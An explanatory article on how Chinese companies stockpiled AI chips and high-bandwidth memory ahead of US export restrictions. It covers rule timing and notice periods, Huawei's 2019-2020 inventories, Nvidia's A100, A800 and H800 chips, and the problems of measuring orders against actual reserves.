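# Stockpiling of AI chips and high-bandwidth memory before export restrictions

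## How an export restriction takes effect and how stockpiling is measured

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and it has widened the restrictions several times. Before a new restriction, Chinese companies have often bought large quantities of finished chips, the memory that goes into them, and the machines that make both. Stockpiling means buying more than current use requires because supply may stop later.

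Companies can stockpile because they often learn of a restriction before it takes effect. Drafts leak, governments negotiate, and many rules give sellers some weeks to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay to its October 2022 rule would have given Chinese users time to acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile supercomputer parts.

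### AI chips, memory and the reasons for the controls

An AI accelerator is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Developers link thousands of them to train an AI model, and need more to run the model for its users. The US company Nvidia designs the best-known accelerators, and China's Huawei designs a rival line called Ascend.

An accelerator's usefulness is limited by how fast it receives data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. One finished unit is an HBM stack, and a large AI chip carries several. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, contrasts 25 gigabytes per second for traditional DRAM with 3.35 terabytes per second for modern HBM. The larger figure matches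 the combined bandwidth of all the stacks on an Nvidia H100, so the comparison slightly overstates HBM's advantage. Even so, the gap is large enough that a processor with slow memory is idle much of the time.

HBM is also expensive and hard to replace. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate production. A Chinese chip designer could therefore have a large die bank (a store of finished but unpackaged processor dies) but too little memory to complete its accelerators.

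BIS gives military and human rights reasons for the controls. In its 2023 rule, it links advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, partly through the AI models that the chips can train. BIS also restricts chipmaking tools, because China could otherwise use them to make the same chips itself. Most of these controls require the exporter to apply to BIS for a licence. For the most advanced items, BIS has usually reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial". The requirements also apply to many goods made abroad with US technology or tools, including South Korean memory.

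### From draft to binding rule

The HBM control of December 2024 went through all the usual stages. It began as a draft inside the government, and drafts can leak to the press. Officials also had reason to talk to other governments, since Japanese, Dutch and South Korean companies sell many of the goods concerned. CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, saying that to stop China buying elsewhere "we have to work with them". Companies also hear of plans, as when BIS consulted its technical advisory committees, through which industry advises it, before the October 2022 rule. Each of these conversations lets more people know about a planned control.

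On Monday 2 December 2024, BIS filed the finished text for public inspection at the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes the US government's daily journal of rules. The office's *Understanding Public Inspection* describes public inspection as a preview that must open at least one business day before publication. Under the *Federal Register Act*, in the National Archives' text, a document can bind people who do not actually know of it once it has been filed.

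BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on the day it was filed and was published on 5 December. Sellers of HBM did not have to obey the new controls until the compliance date, 31 December. The rule was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before or while the public comments on it, and BIS accepted comments until 31 January 2025.

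Some goods could arrive even later under a savings clause, which let deliveries already on their way finish under the old rules. According to BIS's briefing slides, *Revisions/Additions to: Advanced Computing & SME Rule* (2024), a shipment aboard a carrier and heading for port on 6 January had until 3 February, nine weeks after the announcement, to complete its journey. The clause did not cover buyers who had a signed contract but no goods in transit, so it favoured those who took delivery early.

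The formal notice period runs from a restriction's official announcement to the day sellers must comply. For HBM, it lasted 29 days. The informal warning period is the time before the announcement, when leaks, negotiations or official hints lead buyers to expect a restriction. Its start is much harder to date because buyers hear different things and believe them to different degrees.

Reporters and analysts often confuse the dates on which a rule is issued, takes effect and requires compliance. In the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Tang (2026) described a rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 as taking effect immediately. The text of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes it effective on publication, on 19 November. That three-day difference hardly matters here, but a longer one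 can. The AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip licensing, took effect on 13 January 2025 but set a general compliance date of 15 May, four months later, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Anyone who used the effective date as the cut-off would count purchases from February to April as coming after the restriction, although most of the new requirements did not yet bind sellers.

Informal warning is also less reliable than a published deadline. The law firm Wiley Rein called the November 2026 rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on the same subject. Yet according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lawyers generally anticipated some of the revisions but not others. Press reports can also be wrong.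 Data Center Dynamics noted that reports in April 2025 claimed Nvidia's H20 chip would escape new restrictions. Within days, Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

### Notices to a single company

BIS can skip all of these stages by sending an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) explains that each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, and that violating it carries the same penalties as violating any other licence requirement.

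Nvidia received such an order on 26 August 2022. The company said in a statement, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million, Prevent Completion of H100*, that sales of its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China now needed a licence, "effective immediately", so there was no formal notice period. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that BIS sent letters to chip companies before the broad rule of 7 October 2022. Other firms therefore had some weeks' warning and could guess at the rule's contents.

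The two methods can also overlap. In October 2023 BIS announced new chip controls that would take effect about 30 days later, on 17 November. On 23 October, the government told Nvidia that the controls already applied to several of its data-centre chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). This cut the notice period for the most important products from about a month to about a week.

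### Computing limits and China-specific chips

US rules need a number to separate restricted chips from permitted ones. The main one is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

That is just above the limit of 4,800 in the October 2022 rule. But the rule applied to a chip only if its interconnect speed, the rate at which it can exchange data with other chips, was also at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS reasoned that AI training depends on linking many chips together.

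Nvidia could therefore leave the processor almost unchanged and slow the connection. It cut the A800's connection to 400 gigabytes per second and modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Both are China-specific chips, which a maker weakens to stay below the US thresholds. In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect speed.

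TPP is still used for whole facilities. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP (about 2,400 A100s) to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

Buyers could see that a China-specific chip might not stay legal for long. In an unusually direct informal warning, Raimondo said of chips redesigned around a threshold, "I'm going to control it the very next day", according to CSIS.

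### What the figures count

Reports of stockpiling often give a large number of chips or dollars without making clear whether it refers to orders, shipments, installed chips or spare inventory. An order is a request or contract that the buyer may cancel or the seller may never have enough chips to fill. A shipment is a product that has left the seller. An installed chip is in use in a data centre. Spare inventory consists of complete accelerators, HBM stacks or bare dies that the buyer owns but has not yet put to use. Only spare inventory measures a stockpile directly, and buyers have little reason to disclose how much they hold.

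Nvidia's accounts for the H20 show how easily these quantities can be confused. In the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, Nvidia (2025) recorded H20 sales of $4.6 billion, was unable to ship a further $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. Only the $4.6 billion measures shipments. The charge covers Nvidia's own unsold goods and its commitments to suppliers, not a stockpile in China. Adding the three figures would count some chips twice, and the total would not show how many H20s sat unused in China.

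An accurate shipment figure doesn't show why the buyer made the purchase. Suppose a company buys 10,000 accelerators in one quarter and installs them all, then buys 30,000 in the next quarter, just before a restriction. Its data centres would have needed 15,000 of these anyway because its business is growing. Another 10,000 are chips it had planned to buy a quarter later, and buying them early is called front-loading. The last 5,000 are a reserve it would not have bought without the threat of a restriction. Shipment figures would show that purchases tripled, but the reserve accounts for only a sixth of the second quarter's purchases.

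To distinguish front-loaded chips from a reserve, an analyst needs the buyer's earlier plans or a record of how quickly it started using the chips. Inspecting the warehouse would not be enough, because both would be stored together. Later sales would not separate them either. When buyers rush to beat a tax rise, the drop in purchases afterwards shows how much they brought forward, but after an export ban, legal purchases fall whatever the motive was.

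Ordinary growth in demand makes stockpiling especially hard to identify in this market. In November 2026, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2027, up 110% from a year earlier. By then it was largely shut out of the Chinese data-centre market. If customers elsewhere can double their spending in a year with no ban in prospect, a Chinese company that doubles its orders is not necessarily stockpiling.

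Company filings are the best evidence on shipments because listed companies face legal penalties for false figures, but they usually give amounts of money and rarely the number of each chip sold. Shares of revenue can also mislead. Fortune (2024) reported that China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had fallen from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage. Total revenue was growing quickly, so actual sales fell by less than those percentages suggest. Customs data also measure shipments, but only by broad product category, and they miss smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

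Evidence about orders and motives often comes from anonymous sources. They may be the only people who know, but outsiders cannot check their figures, and a source who wants to influence a pending rule has a reason to exaggerate. Estimates of installed chips and spare inventory mostly come from analysts' models, which typically subtract the chips in use from the chips delivered. This magnifies errors. If a country has received one million chips and an analyst believes that 900,000 are running, the estimated reserve is 100,000. If the number running is off by up to 5% either way, the true reserve could be anywhere between 55,000 and 145,000. Some claims include no figure. For example, *Where the Chips Fall* mentions only "evidence of significant stockpiling" in China after the 2022 controls.

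### Main restrictions from 2020 to November 2026

In 2020 the first Trump administration barred the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed. The A100 and H100 notice followed on 26 August 2022, and the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools on 7 October 2022. In 2023 the Netherlands agreed to restrict some of its advanced chipmaking machines, and BIS tightened its chip controls from 17 November. BIS announced the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required compliance from 31 December. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, but said in May that it would not enforce the rule. The government had told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The government then loosened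 its policy for a time. It began to license some H20 sales in August 2025, and on 15 January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's more powerful H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under conditions that Baker McKenzie describes as strict. On 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring (2026), BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences for advanced chips, as they had since November 2023. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and allowed 90 days for data centres already serving Chinese companies on a large scale to obtain a licence.

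## Huawei in 2020 and the Nvidia A100 in 2022

Huawei began to stockpile chips well before the United States cut off its main supply in 2020. This stockpiling is unusually well documented because one company did the buying, its executives discussed it in public, and its annual reports give the value of its inventory. The restriction on Nvidia's A100 in 2022 affected many Chinese companies, and outsiders know far less about what they held.

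### The rules on Huawei in 2019 and 2020

Huawei makes mobile network equipment and smartphones, and needs large numbers of chips for both. On 16 May 2019, BIS placed the company and 68 affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive most US-controlled goods without a licence. It added 46 more affiliates that August.

The listing restricted Huawei's purchases from US chipmakers but left a large gap. Huawei designed many of its own chips, including its phone processors, and paid TSMC to make them in Taiwan, where US rules usually did not apply to them. A Commerce Department official told reporters that Huawei had found workarounds "mainly by using offshore chip fabrication facilities", according to Export Compliance Daily.

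BIS moved to close this gap on 15 May 2020 with a foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under US control if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. Under the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), a factory that relied on such equipment needed a licence to make and deliver chips that Huawei had designed. The rule took effect the same day, but its savings clause exempted chips already in production if they shipped by 14 September. The Commerce official described this as a 120-day allowance, although the deadline was 122 days away, probably because the 120th day fell on a Saturday.

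During this window, a factory could only speed up work on wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) that it had already started, because a new order from Huawei accepted on 16 May could not be delivered in August. TSMC's shipments to Huawei that summer therefore depended on how much Huawei had ordered before the announcement.

Some suppliers probably knew that a rule was coming. BIS wrote in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) that it had worked with many producers to decide how long the savings clause should last. One company had asked for six months, which it considered a more realistic production cycle. BIS refused because no other producer had asked for this. If that company was right about its own factory, some chips it started shortly before 15 May would have missed the deadline.

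The May rule also left Huawei free to buy many foreign chips designed by other companies, such as standard phone processors and memory. BIS ended this on 17 August by extending the rule to chips made with the specified US technology or equipment, whoever had designed them. It kept the September deadline, so suppliers of these chips had 28 days to deliver whatever was already in production.

The 28 days could be quite useful for buying standard chips. Memory makers often have finished chips in a warehouse, and these would have qualified because their production had begun before 17 August. Huawei could in principle buy them immediately if the supplier was willing to sell. There was no such reserve of Huawei's own processors beyond what TSMC was already making.

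### What Huawei held

Most accounts date the buying to 2018, before any of these rules. CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020) cites sources who said it began at the end of that year, soon after Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Huawei's Chip Stockpiling Bring China's 2018 Trade Surplus Down* describes unusually heavy demand throughout the second half of 2018, which would put the start months before the arrest. It also mentions reports of a reserve that would last three months to a year. The purchases were large enough to matter for the whole industry, since one analyst put Huawei at 8% to 9% of world semiconductor demand even without them.

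The best figures come from Huawei's *Annual Report 2019*. Inventories and other contract costs rose from 96.5 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to 167.4 billion yuan at the end of 2019, an increase of 73%, while revenue grew by 19%. The average time goods spent in inventory rose from 77 days to 111.

News reports often treated the 167.4 billion yuan (about $23 billion) as money that Huawei had spent on stockpiling. CnTechPost did so, describing it as spending on chips, components and materials in 2019. It is really the value of everything in stock on one day, including finished phones and network equipment. The breakdown in the accounts gives a better idea of how much could have been chips:

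| Huawei's stock, billion yuan | End of 2018 | End of 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 35.4 | 58.5 | 65% |
| Manufacturing work in progress | 17.1 | 27.1 | 59% |
| Finished goods | 26.3 | 52.2 | 99% |
| Dispatched goods and contract work in progress | 11.4 | 20.5 | 80% |
| Other inventories | 4.3 | 7.0 | 63% |

Chips that Huawei had bought but not yet used would mostly be counted as raw materials, along with screens, batteries and other parts. If raw materials had grown only as fast as revenue, they would have reached about 42 billion yuan. The actual figure was 16 billion yuan (roughly $2.3 billion) higher. That difference is a crude estimate of the extra reserve, but it is far below $23 billion. It would be too low if Huawei had also built chips into equipment ahead of demand, and too high if the extra materials included many ordinary parts.

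Thurrott's *Huawei's Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting* relays a Nikkei Asian Review estimate that Huawei had up to two years' supply of the most essential US components, mainly Intel and AMD server processors and programmable chips from Xilinx. This can be consistent with the 111-day figure, which is an average across all of Huawei's goods, by value. A company can hold two years' supply of a few critical parts without greatly changing that average.

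A reserve of some parts can lose value when others become unavailable. In 2019 Huawei wrote down its inventories by 3.8 billion yuan, up from 5 million the year before. It said the Entity List might prevent it from using certain raw materials and half-finished products. A circuit board designed around a particular US chip is of little use without that chip. Huawei would later face a similar problem with AI processors and high-bandwidth memory.

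These figures stop at the end of 2019, so they exclude the rush of summer 2020. On 31 March 2020, six weeks before the new rule, Huawei's Xu Zhijun told reporters that the company had "large-scale reserves", according to China Banking News' *Huawei's Sales Revenues Rise 19.1% YoY in 2019*. A substantial part of the stockpile thus existed before the 120-day window opened.

The cost of stockpiling is clearer in 2020, when Huawei's operating cash flow fell by 61.5%, to $5.4 billion. It had risen by 22% in 2019 despite the larger stock. In *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*, Barrett (2021) attributes the fall to the rush for chips. Net profit rose slightly in 2020, so weak earnings cannot explain the fall, but other changes in working capital, such as faster payment of suppliers, could account for some of it.

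### How long the phone and base-station chips lasted

Huawei's phone business ran short first. Its rotating chairman, Ken Hu, said in March 2021 that a chip shortage had hurt phone sales. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, estimated then that the stockpile would run out by the end of June, about nine months after the September 2020 cutoff. Huawei had also sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in late 2020, which left more chips for its remaining models.

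Shah's estimate is difficult to check against sales because chip supply was not the only limit on them. Google had withdrawn its Android services from new Huawei phones after the 2019 listing, and many foreign customers did not want a phone without them. Barrett reports that Huawei's phone shipments outside China fell by 41% in the last quarter of 2020. Slow sales would have made the chips last longer, so a phone still on sale in late 2021 would not prove that the original reserve had been large.

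Huawei's supply of chips for network equipment was apparently better. Cha's *Despite Semiconductor Chip Supply Shortage... Chinese Huawei "Stockpiled Enough for 2 Years"* quotes Hu as saying that the current inventory was sufficient for corporate customers. The headline implies that the chips would last two years, but Hu's words could also mean that Huawei had spent two years building the stock. Hu also had a commercial reason to reassure customers who were deciding whether to order equipment.

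Huawei's later results are consistent with this difference between phones and networks, although they don't show when either supply ended. Revenue fell 29%, from 891.4 billion yuan in Huawei's *Annual Report 2020* to 636.8 billion in its *Annual Report 2021*, partly because Huawei had sold Honor. Huawei said that its business with telephone companies was stable in 2021 and that its deliveries were not interrupted. Base stations sell in much smaller numbers than phones, so a given number of chips can supply that business for longer.

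### The A100 letters of August 2022

Chinese buyers of AI chips had far less time than Huawei's 120 days, because the US government's order to Nvidia of 26 August 2022 applied immediately. Nvidia disclosed the order on 31 August. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported that AMD, Nvidia's main US competitor in AI accelerators, received a similar restriction.

Even Nvidia seems to have been unprepared. On 24 August, two days before the order, it issued a sales forecast for the quarter that included about $400 million in potential sales to China of products that the new requirement might affect, according to Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100*. If Nvidia had expected to lose those sales, it would have had good reason to leave them out or warn investors. Its Chinese customers probably knew no more than Nvidia did about the timing, though some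 may have feared some kind of restriction.

On 1 September, Nvidia announced that the US government had given it several temporary permissions. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) lists three. Nvidia could make the exports needed to continue developing the H100, some of which involved its operations in China. It could also make exports to support US customers of the A100 until 1 March 2023, and fulfil A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023.

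The new restriction treated Hong Kong as part of China, but TechTarget interpreted the Hong Kong permission as allowing Nvidia to ship from there to customers outside China. PC Gamer's *US orders Nvidia to halt sale of $400M worth of GPUs* likewise noted that sales to customers in China still required a licence. The permission protected Nvidia's logistics without giving Chinese buyers a year-long grace period, although restricted chips continued to pass through Hong Kong.

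The rule of 7 October 2022 extended the restriction to exporters in general. In the six weeks between the order and the rule, Chinese companies could not buy A100s from Nvidia without a licence. The order bound only Nvidia, so distributors and server makers that already owned A100s could probably still resell some of them legally. The order also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100's computing performance and connection speed, the two measures that the October rule would use.

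### High-Flyer's A100s

By then the A100 had been on the market for about two years, and Chinese companies had bought it through ordinary sales. The $400 million that Nvidia forecast for a single quarter would buy 40,000 A100s at an assumed price of $10,000 each. The true number would be lower, because the forecast also included complete systems, which contain other expensive parts.

The best-known Chinese owner of A100s is High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose founder set up the AI company DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer's cluster is usually said to have about 10,000 installed A100s, which excludes any spare inventory.

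Many later accounts nonetheless describe High-Flyer's chips as a stockpile. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* mentions a DeepSeek model reportedly trained on A100s "stockpiled before the October 2022 controls went into effect". It gives no number, purchase date or reason for buying, and "reportedly" leaves the original source unclear. A company that owned chips before a ban and used them afterwards did not necessarily buy them because it expected the ban.

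Fear of controls may have played a part. Large Chinese technology buyers had learned from Huawei's experience that the United States could cut off a company's chips, and that those who had bought early would cope better. A fund planning to buy several thousand accelerators over a few years might well have decided to take delivery sooner.

Ordinary use is still the better explanation on the available evidence. High-Flyer used machine learning to choose its trades, so it had work for a large cluster before DeepSeek existed. AI accelerators also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so buying thousands of them as insurance against an unannounced rule is expensive. The chips were also running in a cluster, whereas a pure reserve would have stayed in storage. None of this rules out front-loading, which only High-Flyer's original purchasing plan and delivery dates could reveal.

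### A deadline for one company and a surprise for many

Huawei had a deadline and a large stockpile, while the A100's buyers had neither a deadline nor a clearly documented reserve. This contrast is weak evidence that published deadlines cause stockpiling, because Huawei's inventories had already risen by 73% by the end of 2019 and its deadline appeared only in May 2020. The 2019 listing was a much earlier and more useful warning. It showed that the US government was willing to restrict Huawei's supplies, but left the company a year in which TSMC could still make its chips.

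The 120 days, which ended in September, let Huawei receive processors that an immediate ban would have stopped. The number is uncertain, but it was limited to processors that factories had already begun to make, because the window did not cover new orders.

The two cases are also harder to compare because the evidence differs. Huawei had one set of accounts, and its executives said openly that they were buying because of US sanctions. The A100's Chinese customers included internet companies, universities and at least one hedge fund, each with its own plans, and most had no reason to publish their holdings. A stockpile of the same total size would be much harder to detect if it were divided among hundreds of buyers.

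The products differ too. Huawei used up a processor with every phone it sold, so it needed a continuous supply to stay in business, whereas an A100 can keep working for years. A Chinese company that had bought enough A100s for its normal work therefore still had a useful cluster after the ban, even if it had never planned to build a reserve.

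## The A800 and H800 before October 2023

Chinese companies that had not bought enough A100s soon had a legal substitute. On 7 November 2022, one month after the broad controls, Nvidia confirmed it was offering the A800 in China. The H800, based on the faster H100, followed in March 2023. Both chips remained legal until October 2023, and Chinese customers spent billions of dollars on them. They also ordered billions of dollars' worth more that apparently never arrived, and accounts of the stockpiling often mix these undelivered orders with completed purchases.

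### How Nvidia kept the chips legal

The A800 could calculate as fast as the A100, but Nvidia had slowed its connection to other chips to below the October 2022 rule's limit. Nvidia told Reuters that nobody could reprogram the chip to go over the limit, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). Data Center Dynamics gives the connection speed as 300 gigabytes per second, but a distributor's specifications that Reuters examined list 400.

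Nvidia also said that A800 production had begun in the third quarter. If it meant the calendar quarter, it was making the chips before BIS published the rule. It had probably worked from the government's August order, which already took connection speed into account.

The rule still let Nvidia sell nearly all of the H100's computing power in China, in the form of the H800, after cutting the chip's connection speed by about half. An H100 can perform roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. The cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the H800 when Nvidia disclosed it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

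The A800 was worth buying in bulk despite its slower connection, which mattered most to companies that trained large models on thousands of chips. Suppose a training run on A100s takes 100 hours, 20 of which the chips spend waiting for data from one another. On A800s, which connect at two-thirds of the speed, the 20 hours become 30 and the run takes 110 hours. The buyer could make up the difference with about 10% more chips, as long as the extra chips did not add much more waiting. For work that fits on one chip, the slower connection made almost no difference.

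The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took eleven months to close the gap in its export controls after the A800 became public. It had 43 public comments on the October 2022 rule to consider, and it wrote in its 2023 rule that it had also consulted its technical advisory committees extensively about new limits and held discussions with allies.

### Press reports from June 2023

On Tuesday 27 June 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Commerce Department was considering new restrictions on AI chips (NDTV, *US Considering New Restrictions On AI Chip Exports To China*, 2023). The department could act as early as July and would require a licence even for the A800, according to Fox Business' *US weighs new restrictions on AI chip exports to China*. The next day, Bloomberg's sources also said that they expected the proposal in July and that it was aimed partly at the A800 (Bloomberg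 Law, *US Is Planning New AI Chip Export Controls Aimed at Nvidia*, 2023).

The reports named the right chip but wrongly gave July as the month. BIS announced the rule on 17 October, so the informal warning period lasted at least 112 days. A buyer who believed the July date would have hurried to order, then found there was still time to order more.

Large orders had begun before the leak, however. *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (Li, 2023) cites a June report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that all the leading Chinese internet companies with cloud businesses had placed big orders with Nvidia. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia's processors since the start of the year, which may have equalled Nvidia's commercial orders from the whole of China in 2022. The Journal's story did not appear until June 27, so these companies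 had probably ordered without knowing about it.

Chinese technology companies had a commercial reason to buy these chips. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they launched dozens of large language models in 2023, most of which needed Nvidia chips for training. Even without a leak, the companies also had reason to fear a further restriction, because the A800 existed only because of a gap in the rule.

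### The $5 billion of orders in August

The best-known figures come from a Financial Times report of 9 August 2023. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, costing $1 billion, for delivery in 2023, according to Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023). They had also "purchased" another $4 billion of Nvidia processors for delivery in 2024. Both amounts are for orders, and none of the 2024 chips had shipped by then.

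The first amount implies a price of $10,000 per chip:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = $10,000

The same newspaper report put ByteDance's order at nearly 70,000 A800s for about $700 million, which gives the same price per chip. Because the figures share a source, their agreement doesn't independently confirm the price. Data Center Dynamics reported that the order was for 2024, so it was probably part of the $4 billion, not the 100,000 chips due in 2023.

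The four companies' $4 billion of orders for 2024 was probably for well under 400,000 chips. It would have covered 400,000 at the A800 price, but the report did not specify that all the chips were A800s, and H800s cost considerably more.

Nvidia told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). Nvidia had an interest in making the orders look routine while the US government was considering a ban on the product, but its account fits the market at the time. A Chinese model developer told Yicai that supply would stay tight for one or two years, and a shortage gives buyers good reason to order early.

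Qian cites experts who thought that fear of new export controls was also driving the orders, because new controls generally did not affect confirmed orders. If buyers believed this, they could insure themselves cheaply by reserving chips for 2024 without storing them or, perhaps, paying the full price in advance. The belief turned out to be wrong, since the October rule also blocked deliveries on existing orders.

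### Dealer prices and smaller buyers

Companies that could not buy directly from Nvidia paid much more. In the first half of July, a dealer told the Chinese newspaper The Paper that large buyers were paying over 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for each A800 and smaller buyers at least 110,000. Prices had risen by 20% to 30% in about a week, and the dealer said everyone was reluctant to sell.

The big companies' price of $10,000, if it excluded tax, is close to what dealers charged before their prices rose. At the exchange rate of the time, $10,000 was about 72,000 yuan, or 81,000 with China's 13% value-added tax. If 100,000 yuan was the dealers' price after a rise of 20% to 30%, they had previously charged about 77,000 to 83,000 yuan. This comparison leaves out the margin that dealers would normally add.

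By late July, distributors were asking 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for an A800 or H800, and sometimes 500,000, Li writes, citing Tencent Tech News. This range includes the H800, a much more powerful chip, so it doesn't show that the A800's price had more than doubled in two weeks. The early July rise followed so soon after the Journal's report that the leak is the most likely cause. But the rise is weak evidence of how many chips were sold. Dealers who expect a ban have the same reason as customers to hold on to chips, so prices can rise sharply while sales fall.

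Some smaller companies did build reserves. The clearest case is 01.AI, a Beijing start-up that the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023. Lee told Bloomberg that it had bought enough Nvidia chips for the next 18 months (Shilov, *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban*). It had started buying earlier in 2023, partly with money borrowed from Lee's venture capital firm, because "we felt we had to" (Toh, *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements*). The company was stockpiling in the strict sense, since it borrowed to buy chips well ahead of its needs, and it is one of the few buyers to have openly given its motive.

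The size of the reserve is unknown. Shilov points out that "18 months" depends on how large 01.AI's future models would be and how many people would use them. Accelerators keep working for years, so Lee probably meant that the chips would cover planned growth until about May 2025, not that the company would have none after that.

It is also unclear which chips 01.AI had. *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024) reports that it used H800s along with H100s supplied by Alibaba, one of its investors. Lee said the H100s had come into China legally, but Rai does not explain how. Nvidia had needed a licence to sell the H100 there since August 2022, when the chip was only beginning to reach the market.

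The Chinese video platform Kuaishou had 10,000 A800s, according to a September 2023 note by a Morningstar analyst who had met the company. They would have cost about $100 million at the large buyers' price. BNN Bloomberg describes the chips as stockpiled, but the analyst linked them to Kuaishou's plans to build AI into its platform, so some may already have been in use.

### Six days in October

BIS announced the new rule on 17 October. In a filing on the same day, Nvidia (2023) listed chips that would need a licence for China, including the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40S and RTX 4090, a gaming card. The requirement also covered shipments elsewhere to companies headquartered in China, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by taking delivery through a subsidiary in Singapore.

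The Federal Register published the rule on 25 October with an effective date of 17 November, 31 days after the announcement, although Nvidia had told investors that it would take effect 30 days after publication. BIS delayed most of the rule to reduce confusion and help companies comply.

The delay also gave Chinese customers a last chance to receive chips. Nvidia stopped accepting new orders from China for its advanced chips but planned to speed up delivery of some that customers had already ordered for 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in World Trade Scanner's *Nvidia's $5 Billion of China Orders in Limbo After Latest U.S. Curbs*. Nvidia had already delivered the orders for 2023. The plan was a simple case of front-loading, since it would change only the delivery date.

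The government ended this delay on 23 October, six days after the announcement, with a notice to Nvidia. The notice covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that Nvidia had designed or marketed for data centres, including the A800, H800 and L40S. It did not cover the RTX 4090, which was a gaming product. Nvidia disclosed the notice on 24 October but gave no reason for the change, as Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* noted. BIS declined to comment to Export Compliance Daily. Officials may have wanted to stop the early deliveries, which would explain why the notice covered the products Nvidia was hurrying to ship. No public document confirms this.

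In August, Nvidia introduced the L40S, which is better suited to running models than to training them. Weeks before the new rule, some Chinese companies discussed buying more of these chips as an alternative because they expected to lose access to the A800 and H800. The rule restricted those two chips, as the companies had expected, but it also restricted the L40S.

The Journal reported on 31 October that orders from major Chinese companies for 2024 exceeded $5 billion, one source said, and that Nvidia would have to cancel them unless it obtained licences. The $5 billion reported in August included $1 billion for 2023, so the comparable amount was $4 billion. Customers may have added about $1 billion of orders in the meantime, or the two newspapers' sources may have counted different companies. Adding the two totals to get $10 billion would count most of the 2024 orders twice. *Nvidia wobbles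 on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) refers at one point to deliveries planned for 2023, although the orders in doubt were for 2024.

Nvidia did not publish a list of cancelled orders. It said it was allocating the supply to customers in the United States and elsewhere, who were also short of chips. The ban therefore cost Nvidia little at first, but the Chinese companies lost chips they had expected within months.

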